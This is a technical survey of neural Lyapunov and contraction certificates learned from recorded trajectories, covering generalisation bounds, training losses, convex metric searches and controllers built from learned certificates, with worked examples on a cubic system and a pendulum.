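# Neural Lyapunov and contraction certificates for learned controllers, and how their generalisation bounds change with more data

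## Stability certificates and what it means for one to generalise

A stability certificate is a function of a system's state whose behaviour along the system's motion proves that the system settles down. The theory is more than a century old, but engineers have usually had to construct these functions by hand, for systems whose equations they knew. For a walking robot, or a machine steered by a neural network, the equations are often missing or too unwieldy to use. Researchers have therefore begun to train neural networks as certificates, using recorded motion in place of equations. Training can make such a network satisfy the required condition on every recording, but the network generalises only if the condition also holds along unrecorded motion.

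In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) learned a stability certificate from recordings of a damped Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, and mapped the states where the certificate failed. The regions of failure shrank as the number of recordings grew. How many recordings it takes to shrink these regions below a given size, and whether they ever disappear, depends on how failure is defined, and there is more than one reasonable definition.

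### The Lyapunov and contraction conditions

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. A dynamical system is a rule, dx/dt = f(x), that assigns a velocity to every state. Following the rule from a starting state ξ produces a trajectory, whose state at time t is φₜ(ξ). An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there.

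Most machines also take an input u, such as a motor torque, and then the rule is dx/dt = f(x, u). A controller is a function π that chooses the input from the state. Controller and system together form the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input left and is a dynamical system in the first sense. A certificate for a closed loop vouches for that loop only. (A control Lyapunov function asks for less: at every state, some admissible input must make it decrease.)

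*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines several kinds of stability in order of strength. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if trajectories stay within any chosen distance of it, provided they start near enough. It is asymptotically stable if these trajectories also converge to it, and exponentially stable if their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as some constant multiple of e^(−λt), with λ > 0.

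Aleksandr Lyapunov posed the general problem of the stability of motion in a memoir of 1892, which became available in French in 1907, in a translation that Lyapunov revised, according to *Stability, as told by its developers*. With the equilibrium placed at zero, a Lyapunov function V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

The first two conditions make V a kind of height above the target, with its single lowest point at the target. In the third, the gradient ∇V points in the direction of V's fastest increase and f is the velocity, so a negative product means the system is always moving downhill. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy. The method is attractive because all three conditions concern single states, so nobody has to solve for the trajectories. A stricter version of the third condition, dV/dt ≤ −ηV for some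 positive rate η, forces V to decay exponentially.

Lyapunov's conditions refer to a known target. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, in *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* (1998), compared trajectories with one another instead. Let δ be the tiny gap between two neighbouring trajectories. A contraction metric M(x) is a positive definite matrix that varies with the state and measures the squared length of the gap as δᵀM(x)δ. The system contracts at rate α > 0 where

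(∂f/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂f/∂x) + dM/dt ⪯ −2αM.

The matrix ∂f/∂x describes how velocity changes from a state to its neighbours, so the first two terms give the rate at which the flow itself stretches or squeezes the gap. The term dM/dt accounts for the change in the metric M as the two trajectories move through the state space. The sign ⪯ means that the inequality must hold in every direction the gap might point. Where it holds, the squared length shrinks at a rate of at least 2α, and the length at a rate of at least α. As Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) explain in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, the squared length therefore serves as a Lyapunov function. Contraction suits machines that must follow a moving reference, because it does not single out any one trajectory.

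### A system small enough to check by hand

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the one-dimensional system

dx/dt = −x + x³.

It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Near zero the term −x dominates and pulls the state in. Beyond ±1 the cubic term wins and drives the state away. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever x is nonzero and |x| < 1, zero at ±1 and positive beyond. So V proves that every start strictly between −1 and 1 converges to zero. Nothing is lost in this case, since no start outside that interval converges to zero. The decay does slow down towards the edge: dV/dt equals −2(1 − x²)V, so V shrinks at a rate of at least 1.5 while |x| ≤ 0.5, but only 0.38 is guaranteed for |x| ≤ 0.9.

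The simplest contraction metric is the constant M = 1, which measures distance the same way at every x. The condition then reduces to −1 + 3x² ≤ −α, which a positive α can satisfy only where |x| is below 1/√3, about 0.577. Between 0.577 and 1, every trajectory heads for zero, but neighbouring trajectories first move apart. At x = 0.95 the velocity is −0.093 and at x = 0.90 it is −0.171, so the inner trajectory moves towards zero faster and the gap of 0.05 widens before it closes. The Lyapunov function decreases steadily even here because it tracks each trajectory's approach to zero, while the constant metric tracks the distance between trajectories.

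The metric M(x) = 1/(1 − x²)³, which magnifies distances near ±1, satisfies the contraction condition with α = 1 at every state between −1 and 1. This is because the rescaled variable z = x/√(1 − x²) obeys dz/dt = −z, so all gaps in z shrink at the same rate. The violation under M = 1 therefore depends on the choice of metric as much as on the system. Learning a state-dependent metric means using data to search for one that satisfies the condition.

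### Trajectories that fail, states that fail, and regions without failures

Suppose that an experimenter has a candidate V and a way of launching trajectories from random starts, which follow some distribution D. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, define a violation function that scans a whole trajectory for its worst moment:

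h(ξ, V) = the largest value over time t of ∇V(φₜ(ξ))·f(φₜ(ξ)) + ηV(φₜ(ξ)).

If h is zero or less, V decays at rate η all along the trajectory from ξ. The failure probability is the chance that it does not, for a fresh start from the same distribution:

err(V) = P[h(ξ, V) > 0], with ξ drawn from D.

Boffi and colleagues replace the Lyapunov condition in this definition with a general one, so that it also covers contraction metrics. A trajectory counts as a failure if it violates the condition at any instant.

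In the cubic system, let the starts be uniform on [−1.1, 1.1], and let each recording last half a unit of time. (The limit matters because starts beyond ±1 run off to infinity, the outermost after about 0.88 units.) The failure probability then depends on the condition as well as on the system:

| Condition required along the trajectory | Starts that satisfy it | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
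| V = x² decreases | \|x\| < 1 | 9.1% |
| V = x² decays at rate 0.38 or faster | \|x\| ≤ 0.9 | 18.2% |
| Gaps shrink under the metric M = 1 | \|x\| < 0.577 | 47.5% |

Trajectories that start between 0.9 and 1 violate the second condition but still converge to zero. A violation means that the proof fails for that trajectory, which may nevertheless be stable.

The failure probability can differ greatly from the share of states at which the condition fails. A different candidate for the cubic system might decrease along the motion everywhere between −1 and 1 except where |x| lies between 0.10 and 0.11. These two bands make up 1% of the interval, but every trajectory that starts further out has to cross one of them on its way to zero. If starting points are uniform on [−1, 1] and recordings last, say, ten time units, about 90% of trajectories fail.

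Some published guarantees apply to individual states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), on certificates for systems with random noise, uses a theorem that bounds the probability of a violation at a state drawn at random from a chosen distribution. A 1% bound of this kind would be compatible with the candidate just described. For a machine that must complete whole runs, the trajectory-level number is more informative, and it is stricter whenever many trajectories pass through the same places.

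A certified region is a set of states for which the condition has been proved to hold without exception, so the guarantee is not probabilistic. Proving convergence also requires that trajectories stay inside the region, because in two or more dimensions a trajectory can steadily lower V and still leave, entering states the proof does not cover. Tedrake therefore uses regions of the form V(x) ≤ ρ, which a trajectory cannot leave without raising V. In the cubic system, any ρ below 1 works.

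### Two probabilities and a premise

In the example, V = x² fails on one start in eleven, but a small set of recordings may not show this. The chance that 20 independent starts all miss the bad part is (10/11)²⁰, or about 0.15. With 50 starts it is about 0.0085. An experimenter whose 20 recordings show no failure could not tell from those recordings alone that the function fails on other starts.

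This is why a generalisation bound contains two probabilities. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, write the target for a certificate V_N learned from N trajectories as

P^N { P[V_N fails on a new trajectory] ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability is the failure probability, taken over new trajectories with the certificate held fixed. The outer probability is taken over random draws of the N training trajectories, and 1 − β is the confidence. Such guarantees are usually called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the tolerated failure probability (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*). The confidence describes the procedure that produces certificates, which yields a false bound with probability at most β over the draw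 of training trajectories. Any particular certificate has a fixed failure probability, which the experimenter does not know.

The bound is simple to derive for a function fixed before the data arrive. If the function's failure probability exceeds ε, the probability of seeing no failures in N trajectories is below (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to β gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N), a bound that holds with confidence 1 − β. At 99% confidence, the bound is 20.6% after 20 trajectories without a failure and 8.8% after 50. Rickard and colleagues use the same reasoning to check directly whether trajectories meet a specification, without a certificate. With 1,000 trajectories that all meet the specification and β = 10⁻⁵, they get a bound of 1.1%.

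That simple formula does not apply to a learned certificate, because training uses the data to choose the function. If each of 100 candidates fails on about 9.1% of starts, any one of them passes on all 50 recorded trajectories with probability 0.0085, but the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 0.85, and training selects for candidates that pass. Bounds for learned certificates therefore have to account for the range of functions training can choose from, so they depend on quantities such as the number of adjustable parameters as well as the number of trajectories.

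A stronger guarantee removes ε and states that every trajectory is safe. Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that gives this guarantee, with a stated confidence, by sampling pairs of successive states. The earlier method needed 257,149 samples to certify, at 99% confidence, that a simulated motor avoids an unsafe set. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories and accepted a 1% risk. On a four-dimensional system, 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, because it has to sample the state space densely enough to reason about the gaps between samples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

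All the probabilistic bounds above assume that the training starts are independent draws from D, and that the new trajectory comes from the same D and the same dynamics. Fifty excerpts from one long run therefore do not count as fifty independent trajectories. Samari and colleagues remark that collecting a separate run for every sample is often so costly that these methods mainly suit simulators.

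The training data may not match the conditions in which the certificate is used. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a failure probability below 1% takes tens of thousands of trajectories for a high-dimensional system. Realistically, only a simulator can supply that many, but the certificate has to hold on hardware that behaves somewhat differently. A similar problem arises when the controller keeps learning. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that a certificate trained only on states that past controllers visited may fail at states that later ones reach.

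Even the cubic system is sensitive to this. If the initial states for training are uniform on [−0.95, 0.95], V = x² decreases along every trajectory and its failure probability is exactly zero. If the coefficient of x³ then rises from 1 to 1.5, a change Tedrake uses as an example of model uncertainty, V decreases only where |x| is below √(2/3), about 0.816, and 14% of initial states from the same distribution fail.

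## Learning a certificate from recorded trajectories

The unknown dynamics f appear in the Lyapunov condition only in the product ∇V(x)·f(x). Along a trajectory, f(x) is the state's velocity ẋ, so anyone who can record the motion can estimate ẋ and check the condition without knowing f. Boffi and colleagues use this substitution to search for a function V that satisfies the condition along every recorded trajectory. Their method applies to a closed loop with a fixed controller and a fully observable state.

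### Recording the data and setting the constraints

The simplest example is a simulated damped pendulum of unit mass and length, whose state is its angle and angular velocity. Boffi and colleagues drew 1,000 initial states uniformly from the square where both lie between −2 and 2. They simulated each for eight seconds and saved the state every 0.02 seconds, which gave 400 points per trajectory and 400,000 in all.

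The next step is to estimate velocities from the saved states. For this they used a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a parabola to five consecutive readings and takes its slope at the middle one:

ẋ(t) ≈ [2x(t+2Δ) + x(t+Δ) − x(t−Δ) − 2x(t−2Δ)] / (10Δ), with Δ = 0.02 seconds.

Dividing by a small time step amplifies noise. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, the estimated velocity has an error of about 16σ, so an angle sensor off by 0.01 radians gives velocities off by about 0.16 radians per second. The simulated pendulum has no sensor noise, and the theory assumes exact derivatives. Boffi and colleagues leave noisy observations to future work.

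In discrete time, the condition compares V at one recorded state with V at the next, so it needs no derivatives. Boffi and colleagues used this discrete-time condition for a simulated four-legged robot, whose velocities jump when its feet hit the ground. Rickard and colleagues also train their certificates this way.

With states and velocities in hand, the search is for a V, within a chosen family of functions, such that

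∇V(x)·ẋ + ηV(x) ≤ −γ

at every recorded point. The number γ > 0 is the margin. Without it, V could barely meet the condition on the training trajectories and violate it on others that start right beside them. The margin also enters the theorem that bounds the failure probability, where a smaller γ gives a weaker bound. Its absolute size means little, since multiplying V by ten multiplies the left-hand side by ten and certifies exactly the same trajectories. What counts is the margin relative to how large V and its gradient may become.

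The condition cannot hold with a constant margin all the way to the target. Both V and its gradient are zero there, so the left-hand side approaches zero as a trajectory settles and must at some point exceed −γ. The pendulum's swing shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 in eight seconds, so a V that is roughly quadratic near the target shrinks by a factor of about nine million. Either the recordings must stop early or the condition must leave out a neighbourhood of the target. Rickard and colleagues take the second approach and require V to fall only until the trajectory reaches a goal set. They take the difference between the highest value of V among the initial states and the level that marks the goal, and divide it by the number of time steps. If V falls by more than this amount at every step, the trajectory reaches the goal within that number of steps.

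### A network that is positive by construction

An ordinary neural network could output negative values, or a nonzero value at the target. Boffi and colleagues rule this out by using the network only as an ingredient of V:

V(x) = xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + I)x = |L(x)ᵀx|² + |x|².

Here L(x) is a matrix whose entries are the network's outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Whatever the network outputs, V is zero at x = 0 and at least |x|² everywhere else. For the pendulum, the network has two state variables as inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units, and eight outputs, which form the 2 × 4 matrix L(x). It has about 1,200 weights. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses a similar form, V = xᵀP(x)x, and contrasts it with generic networks, for which positivity has to come from the training loss or a later check.

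This construction does not guarantee that V decreases along the motion, or even that V increases steadily with distance from the target. In one dimension, if L(x)L(x)ᵀ is 10 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, V is 11 at the nearer state and only 4 at the farther one, so V would have to rise along a trajectory moving inwards from 2 to 1. V then has a peak between the target and 2, where its gradient is zero. At any such critical point away from the target, ∇V·ẋ + ηV reduces to ηV, which is positive, so the condition fails there whatever the system does. *PolarNet* (2026) describes training failures of this kind in earlier methods, which can stop learning from converging, and proposes a network with a single critical point by design.

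### The hinge loss, and what a small loss leaves open

Gradient-based training cannot easily impose 400,000 hard constraints on a network. Boffi and colleagues therefore minimise a penalty for breaking them:

loss(θ) = Σ ReLU(∇V(x)·ẋ + ηV(x)) + λ|θ|².

The sum runs over all recorded points, θ is the list of network weights, and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. This is a hinge loss, so a point adds to the sum only if it violates the condition, and it adds the size of the violation. The last term keeps the weights small. Training for the pendulum used η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 passes over the data with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

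If the hinge terms reach zero, V satisfies the condition at every recorded point. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) call this property observation compatibility in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, and distinguish it from the stronger property of being a Lyapunov function throughout a region.

If the hinge terms are small but still positive after training, even the weaker property does not hold, and the size of the loss does not determine how many trajectories fail. Suppose the condition fails by 0.0001 at one point on each of the 1,000 pendulum trajectories. The hinge terms add up to only 0.1, or 0.00000025 per recorded point, yet every training trajectory counts as a failure.

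Such violations are most likely near the target, where V is nearly flat and a violation adds almost nothing to the loss. Every trajectory that settles passes through this neighbourhood. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) encountered this problem with a related loss in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. They divided the penalty by V so that violations close to the target count more.

The pendulum loss also contains no constant margin, and its weight penalty discourages one. If every recorded point strictly satisfied the condition, the hinge terms would be flat and the optimiser could lower the loss by shrinking the weights. At a minimum with nonzero weights, at least one recorded point therefore lies exactly on the boundary of the condition or violates it. But the bound on the failure probability assumes that all training trajectories satisfy the condition with margin γ. Boffi and colleagues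 say their analysis extends straightforwardly to soft constraints. To deal with leftover loss, Rickard and colleagues instead discard the trajectories that determined the trained certificate, train again on the rest, and repeat until the loss is low enough. The discarded trajectories still count in their bound and make it looser.

Another response is to relax the condition itself, which can be harmless or fatal depending on how it is done. The controller of the four-legged robot brings it back to a standing position only up to a small error, so no V could decrease all the way to zero. Boffi and colleagues therefore require

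V(next state) ≤ 0.945 V(current state) + 0.025.

Applying this inequality repeatedly brings V down towards 0.025/0.055, or about 0.45. Since V is at least |x|², the distance from the standing position ends up no greater than about 0.67, so the relaxed condition still proves convergence to a neighbourhood of that position.

Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, applied a hinge loss to altitude data from an airliner, then relaxed the decrease condition to dV/dt ≤ ε, with the smallest ε that held for all the samples. For a stretch of normal flight, ε was 4.89, and Shen concluded that the aircraft was stable in that window. That conclusion does not follow, because some finite ε exists for any finite recording, even of a diverging system, and the relaxed condition lets V grow forever.

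### Contraction metrics from pairs of trajectories

The contraction condition is harder to check from data because it contains ∂f/∂x, and a single trajectory gives the velocity only at the states it visits, not at their neighbours. Boffi and colleagues address this with a reformulation from *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012), which treats the gap δx between neighbouring trajectories as part of the state. The gap evolves as δẋ = (∂f/∂x)δx, so measuring its rate of change gives the effect of ∂f/∂x on δx.

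In practice, they draw an initial state, add a small random displacement, and simulate both starts. The difference between the two runs serves as δx. They fit smooth curves to the first run and to the difference, differentiate the curves to get ẋ and δẋ, and look for a metric M that satisfies

2δxᵀM(x)δẋ + δxᵀ(dM/dt)δx ≤ −2α δxᵀM(x)δx

along the recordings. The left-hand side is the rate of change of the squared gap, and dM/dt follows from M and ẋ.

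The gap between two runs has to stay small because it obeys the equation for δẋ only approximately. In the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³, a gap of 0.005 at x = 0.5 shrinks 3% more slowly than the equation predicts, while a gap of 0.1 shrinks 64% more slowly. For a simulated six-dimensional system, Boffi and colleagues drew displacements of at most 0.005 and discarded every pair whose gap reached 0.01 during the two-second run. They allowed some growth because a gap can widen in ordinary distance while it shrinks under the metric.

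The method suits simulators better than hardware, because sensor errors of a few thousandths would obscure a gap of 0.005 and a physical machine is hard to start twice from almost the same state. Discarding the pairs that the system drives furthest apart also changes the distribution, so a statistical guarantee covers only new pairs that would pass the same filter. Each pair also tests only one direction of the gap at each state it visits, but a contraction metric must satisfy the contraction condition in every direction. A learned metric can therefore pass the test on nearly all new pairs and still fail the full condition at some of the states they visit.

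### A convex version of the search

For metrics, Boffi and colleagues used polynomials in place of networks. Each entry of M(x) is a weighted sum of monomials, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, and the optimiser chooses the weights. This makes every recorded point a linear constraint. The Lyapunov case shows why: take V(x) = ax² + bx⁴ in the cubic system, and suppose a recording contains x = 0.5 with ẋ = −0.375. Requiring V to decay at rate 1 there gives

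(a + 0.5b)(−0.375) + 0.25a + 0.0625b ≤ 0, or a + b ≥ 0.

The unknowns a and b appear only to the first power, however nonlinear the system is.

Positivity must hold at every state, including those that no recording visits. Boffi and colleagues impose it through sum-of-squares programming, requiring the polynomial yᵀ(M(x) − μI)y, in the variables x and y, to be a sum of squared polynomials. This makes the polynomial nonnegative everywhere and keeps M(x) at least as large as μI. A solver can express the requirement as a convex constraint on a matrix. It then finds the weights with the smallest squared length that satisfy all the constraints. The decrease condition still holds only at the recorded points.

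Because the problem is convex, the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Apart from numerical error, it either finds the best metric in the family or establishes that none fits the data. When a network's training ends with a positive loss, however, it is unclear whether the family contains no suitable V or the optimiser missed it. Convexity also allows sharper bounds on the failure probability.

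The number of weights grows quickly with the state dimension and the degree of the polynomials. With monomials up to degree two, the six-dimensional metric has 588 weights. With monomials up to degree four, a metric for the four-legged robot's 16-dimensional state would have about 659,000. Boffi and colleagues note that a neural network can replace the polynomials, with soft constraints and with positivity imposed only along trajectories, but positivity may then fail elsewhere.

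### Growing a region, or learning a model

Other methods need different information and give different guarantees. Richards and colleagues learn the region of attraction of a given controller, the set of states from which the closed loop returns to its target. Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, learn a model of the machine together with a metric. None of the methods in the table needs the equations in advance, but two need a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how quickly a function changes between states.

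| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Boffi and colleagues | Trajectories from random starts | A limit on the failure probability, if the condition holds with a margin on all training trajectories |
| Richards and colleagues | The next state from any chosen state, and a Lipschitz constant | Decrease throughout a certified region |
| Hsieh and colleagues | The velocity at any chosen state, and a Lipschitz constant | Decrease throughout a certified region |
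| Singh and colleagues | Recorded states, inputs and velocities | Nothing about the true system |

Richards and colleagues write V as φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network built so that only the target maps to zero. This construction requires each layer to be at least as wide as the one before it. They start training from a small region V(x) ≤ c where they have verified that V decreases. They sample states from a somewhat larger region V(x) ≤ αc, with α > 1, and simulate them forward. States that end up inside the verified region count as safe, because trajectories that enter it converge to the target. They then train V so that its level sets enclose more of the safe states, and repeat the verification.

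The verification checks the change in V over one time step at each point of a grid. Suppose this change has Lipschitz constant K and every state is within τ of a grid point. If V falls by more than Kτ at every grid point, it also falls at every state between them. This condition cannot hold close to the target, where the change tends to zero, so any such check must leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. On a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, the certified region grew to cover most of the true region of attraction, a larger share than either of two standard constructions covered. The region is not guaranteed to grow in general, and it can shrink between updates.

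Boffi and colleagues count this method among those without a formal guarantee for new trajectories. The training step has no such guarantee, but the grid check covers every trajectory that starts in the certified region, provided the Lipschitz constant is correct. Recordings alone cannot prove that a proposed constant is large enough, although they can show that it is too small. Covering a region with a grid also takes many samples, so Hsieh and colleagues sample densely only where the proof is difficult. They certify two- and three-dimensional systems with a few thousand samples, whereas an earlier method with an even grid used nine million for a Van der Pol oscillator.

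Another strategy is to estimate the equations first. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) fits the velocity field to noisy samples and then constructs a Lyapunov function for the fitted field. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also identifies the dynamics first, then trains and verifies a neural controller and a Lyapunov function together. A fitted model also makes it possible to use methods that require equations, such as *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), whose training algorithm takes the dynamics f as an input. A proof about the model applies to the real system only if there is a reliable bound on the model's error.

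Singh and colleagues fit a model of how the machine responds to its inputs, and constrain it to admit a control contraction metric, under which some choice of input can always make gaps shrink. The constraint multiplies the unknown model by the unknown metric, so they alternate between the two, optimising one while holding the other fixed. They impose the constraint only at sampled states. *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics* (Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes the metric and its rate as serving "solely as regularizers", meaning that they steer the fit towards models that a controller can stabilise.

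The metric worked well as a regulariser. Singh and colleagues trained models of a simulated planar quadrotor on as few as 100 measurements, planned 120 flights with each model, and had a standard feedback controller follow the plans. Many flights became unstable with ordinary regression, while all 120 kept a bounded error with the contraction constraint, although the earlier version of the paper reports one mild instability. In tests on a real quadrotor, with models trained on 150 noisy measurements, the quadrotor crashed repeatedly with the ordinary model but completed the manoeuvre with the constrained one, grazing the floor slightly. Prediction error would not have shown which fitting method was better. Among the ordinary regression models, error on 2,000 fresh measurements was lowest without regularisation, yet the model fitted that way produced unstable flights even with 1,000 training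 measurements.

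## Building controllers from learned certificates

A Lyapunov function learned from recordings certifies a closed loop that already works. It can also help design a different controller, because its gradient shows which directions of motion decrease the function. The simplest method computes, at each state, the smallest input that makes the function decrease fast enough. This requires knowing how inputs affect the motion, which recordings of a single controller do not show. Most methods therefore start from a model of the dynamics, and many train the controller and the certificate together.

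### The smallest input that makes V decrease

Many machines obey a rule of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without any input and g describes what the inputs add to it. For such systems, Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, define a control Lyapunov function as a function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and unbounded far away. In addition, every state other than the target must have some input u for which

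∇V·f + (∇V·g)u < 0.

A Lyapunov function for a closed loop with controller π also meets the decrease condition for a control Lyapunov function wherever it decreases. That condition requires only that some input u make the function decrease at state x, and u = π(x) does.

Suppose V must decay at rate η. Let a = ∇V·f + ηV, the amount by which V breaks the decay condition when the input is zero, and let b = gᵀ∇V, which gives the effect of each input on V. The decay condition becomes a + b·u ≤ 0. If a ≤ 0, the smallest suitable input is zero. If a > 0, the input should point directly against b, because any part of it at right angles to b adds to its size without changing V. Setting u = −sb turns the condition into a − s|b|² ≤ 0, and the smallest s that satisfies it is a/|b|². The rule is therefore

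u = −(a/|b|²) b if a > 0, and u = 0 otherwise.

For example, adding an input to the cubic system gives dx/dt = −x + x³ + u. With V = x² and η = 1, we get a = x²(2x² − 1) and b = 2x. The input u is zero while |x| is below 1/√2, about 0.707. For larger |x|, u = x/2 − x³, which makes dx/dt = −x/2.

| State x | Velocity without input | Smallest input | Velocity with this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
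| 0.9 | −0.171 | −0.279 | −0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.528 | −1.128 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | −7 | −1 |

With the rule, the state converges from every starting point, including those beyond ±1, but the input grows roughly with the cube of x. If the motor's input cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, no controller can make V decrease where |x| > 1.325, because the magnitude of x³ − x exceeds 1 there.

In this example, b is zero only at the target. In higher dimensions it can be zero at other states, where no input affects V. If V decreases at such a state without input, but more slowly than η requires, the rule has no solution there and gives very large inputs nearby. Pauli and Barreau simulated the rule on a Van der Pol oscillator, using a quadratic V derived by hand. Its inputs reached 7,113, while those of a linear controller stayed below 17. Eduardo Sontag's 1989 formula doesn't require choosing a rate, and its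 inputs peaked at 42 with the same V. It also applies an input where the system would settle without one, such as −0.69 at x = 0.5 in the cubic example.

### Why the rule needs g

The learning methods of the previous section check V against recorded velocities, so they don't need f or g. If the recordings all come from one controller π, they determine only the sum f + gπ. Many combinations of f and g give the same sum but predict different effects for a different input.

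For the cubic system, recordings made with u = 0 are the same whether the true rule is −x + x³ + u or −x + x³ − u, so they lead to the same V. Under the second rule, the input of −1.128 at x = 1.2 would raise the outward velocity from 0.528 to 1.656. Smaller errors in the input's modelled effect can also make the controller fail. If the motor delivers only 80% of that effect, the state still moves inwards at x = 1.2, but at x = 2 the velocity is 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 and the state moves outwards.

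Engineers can sometimes derive g from mechanics. For example, a torque u on a pendulum with mass m and length ℓ adds u/(mℓ²) to the angular acceleration. Otherwise, they can record data while varying the input independently of the state, then fit a model to the data. Even if g is correct, the new controller produces different trajectories, which may reach states where the learned V fails.

### Cancelling an unknown disturbance

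Boffi and colleagues built an adaptive controller that needs g but not f. They started from the damped pendulum and the V that they had trained on 1,000 undisturbed trajectories, then added a motor and a disturbance:

dω/dt = −2ω − 9.81 sin θ − κ c·φ(t) + u.

Here θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity and φ(t) a list of ten sine waves with random frequencies. The ten weights in c are random, and κ sets the strength of the disturbance. The controller has access to the sine waves but not to the weights. It keeps an estimate ĉ of them, applies the input u = κ ĉ·φ(t), and updates the estimate by

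dĉ/dt = −15 (∂V/∂ω) φ(t).

With a perfect estimate, the input would cancel the disturbance, and the pendulum would settle through its own damping. Neither formula contains the gravity or damping terms. The design relies only on the motor and the disturbance acting on ω in the same way.

The proof of convergence adds the term (κ/30)|e|² to the Lyapunov function V, where e = ĉ − c is the error in the estimate. V alone changes at the rate ∇V·f + κ(∂V/∂ω)(e·φ), whose second part can have either sign. Under the update above, the added term changes at the rate −κ(∂V/∂ω)(e·φ), which cancels that part. The sum therefore changes at the rate ∇V·f, which is negative away from the target. As a result, V and e stay bounded and the state tends to zero, although ĉ need not approach c.

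Boffi and colleagues simulated disturbances of strength κ = 1, 6 and 10. The typical size of the disturbance is about 2.2κ, so at κ = 10 it is about 22, more than twice the largest pull of gravity. The controller brought the pendulum towards its target at all three strengths, whereas without adaptation the disturbance drove it far away. The proof assumes that V decreases at every state, but training on trajectories does not establish this. The simulated motor also had no torque limit, and the task was easier than stabilising a machine because the undisturbed pendulum comes to rest without control.

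### Training the controller and the certificate together

A certificate for a weak controller can cover only a small region, and a better controller needs a new certificate. Joint training adjusts the controller and certificate together. This makes the search non-convex for polynomial methods, because the decrease condition multiplies two unknowns, ∇V and u. Neural network training is already non-convex. However, velocities recorded under one controller no longer apply once training changes it, so joint methods compute velocities from the system's equations or a learned model.

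Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, alternate between a learner and a falsifier. The learner samples states and adjusts V and the controller by gradient descent to reduce

average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt)] + V(0)².

The first term is needed because V is an ordinary neural network. The controller is nearly always linear in practice. Its weights start at those of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller designed for the linearised system, because gradient descent has difficulty finding good controllers from random weights.

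The falsifier then searches for a state, outside a tiny ball around the target, where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. Each state it finds is added to the training set, and the learner resumes. The loop ends when the falsifier, an exhaustive solver, proves that the region contains no such state. Because the solver tolerates a small numerical error, it may return states that only nearly violate these conditions, but training on them does no harm. To enlarge the region of attraction, Chang and colleagues add a loss term that controls how quickly V rises with distance from the target.

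The method was tested on an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering ducted fan, and balancing robots with two and three links. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) reports that in some cases the region of attraction was 600% larger than the one LQR guarantees.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in the vehicle result. A vehicle has to keep its wheels turned to stay on a circular path, but the published code forces the steering input to zero when the vehicle is exactly on the path. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the guarantee does not apply. Later controllers often rule this out by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at the current state, then adding the input that holds the system at the target.

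### Following a moving reference

Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, train a controller to follow a moving reference, together with a contraction metric M. The controller takes the current state x, the reference state x\* and the reference input u\*. Its structure guarantees that it returns u\* when x = x\*, so the reference is a trajectory of the closed loop. If the closed loop contracts, every other trajectory converges to the reference.

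The condition is the contraction inequality for the closed loop,

(A + gK)ᵀM + M(A + gK) + dM/dt ≺ −2αM,

where A describes how the velocity changes with the state at a fixed input, and K how the controller's output changes with the state. Since the equations are known, every term can be computed at a single point. The training set therefore contains no trajectories, only 130,000 independently sampled combinations of x, x\* and u\*. At each one, the loss tests the inequality along randomly chosen directions and penalises violations.

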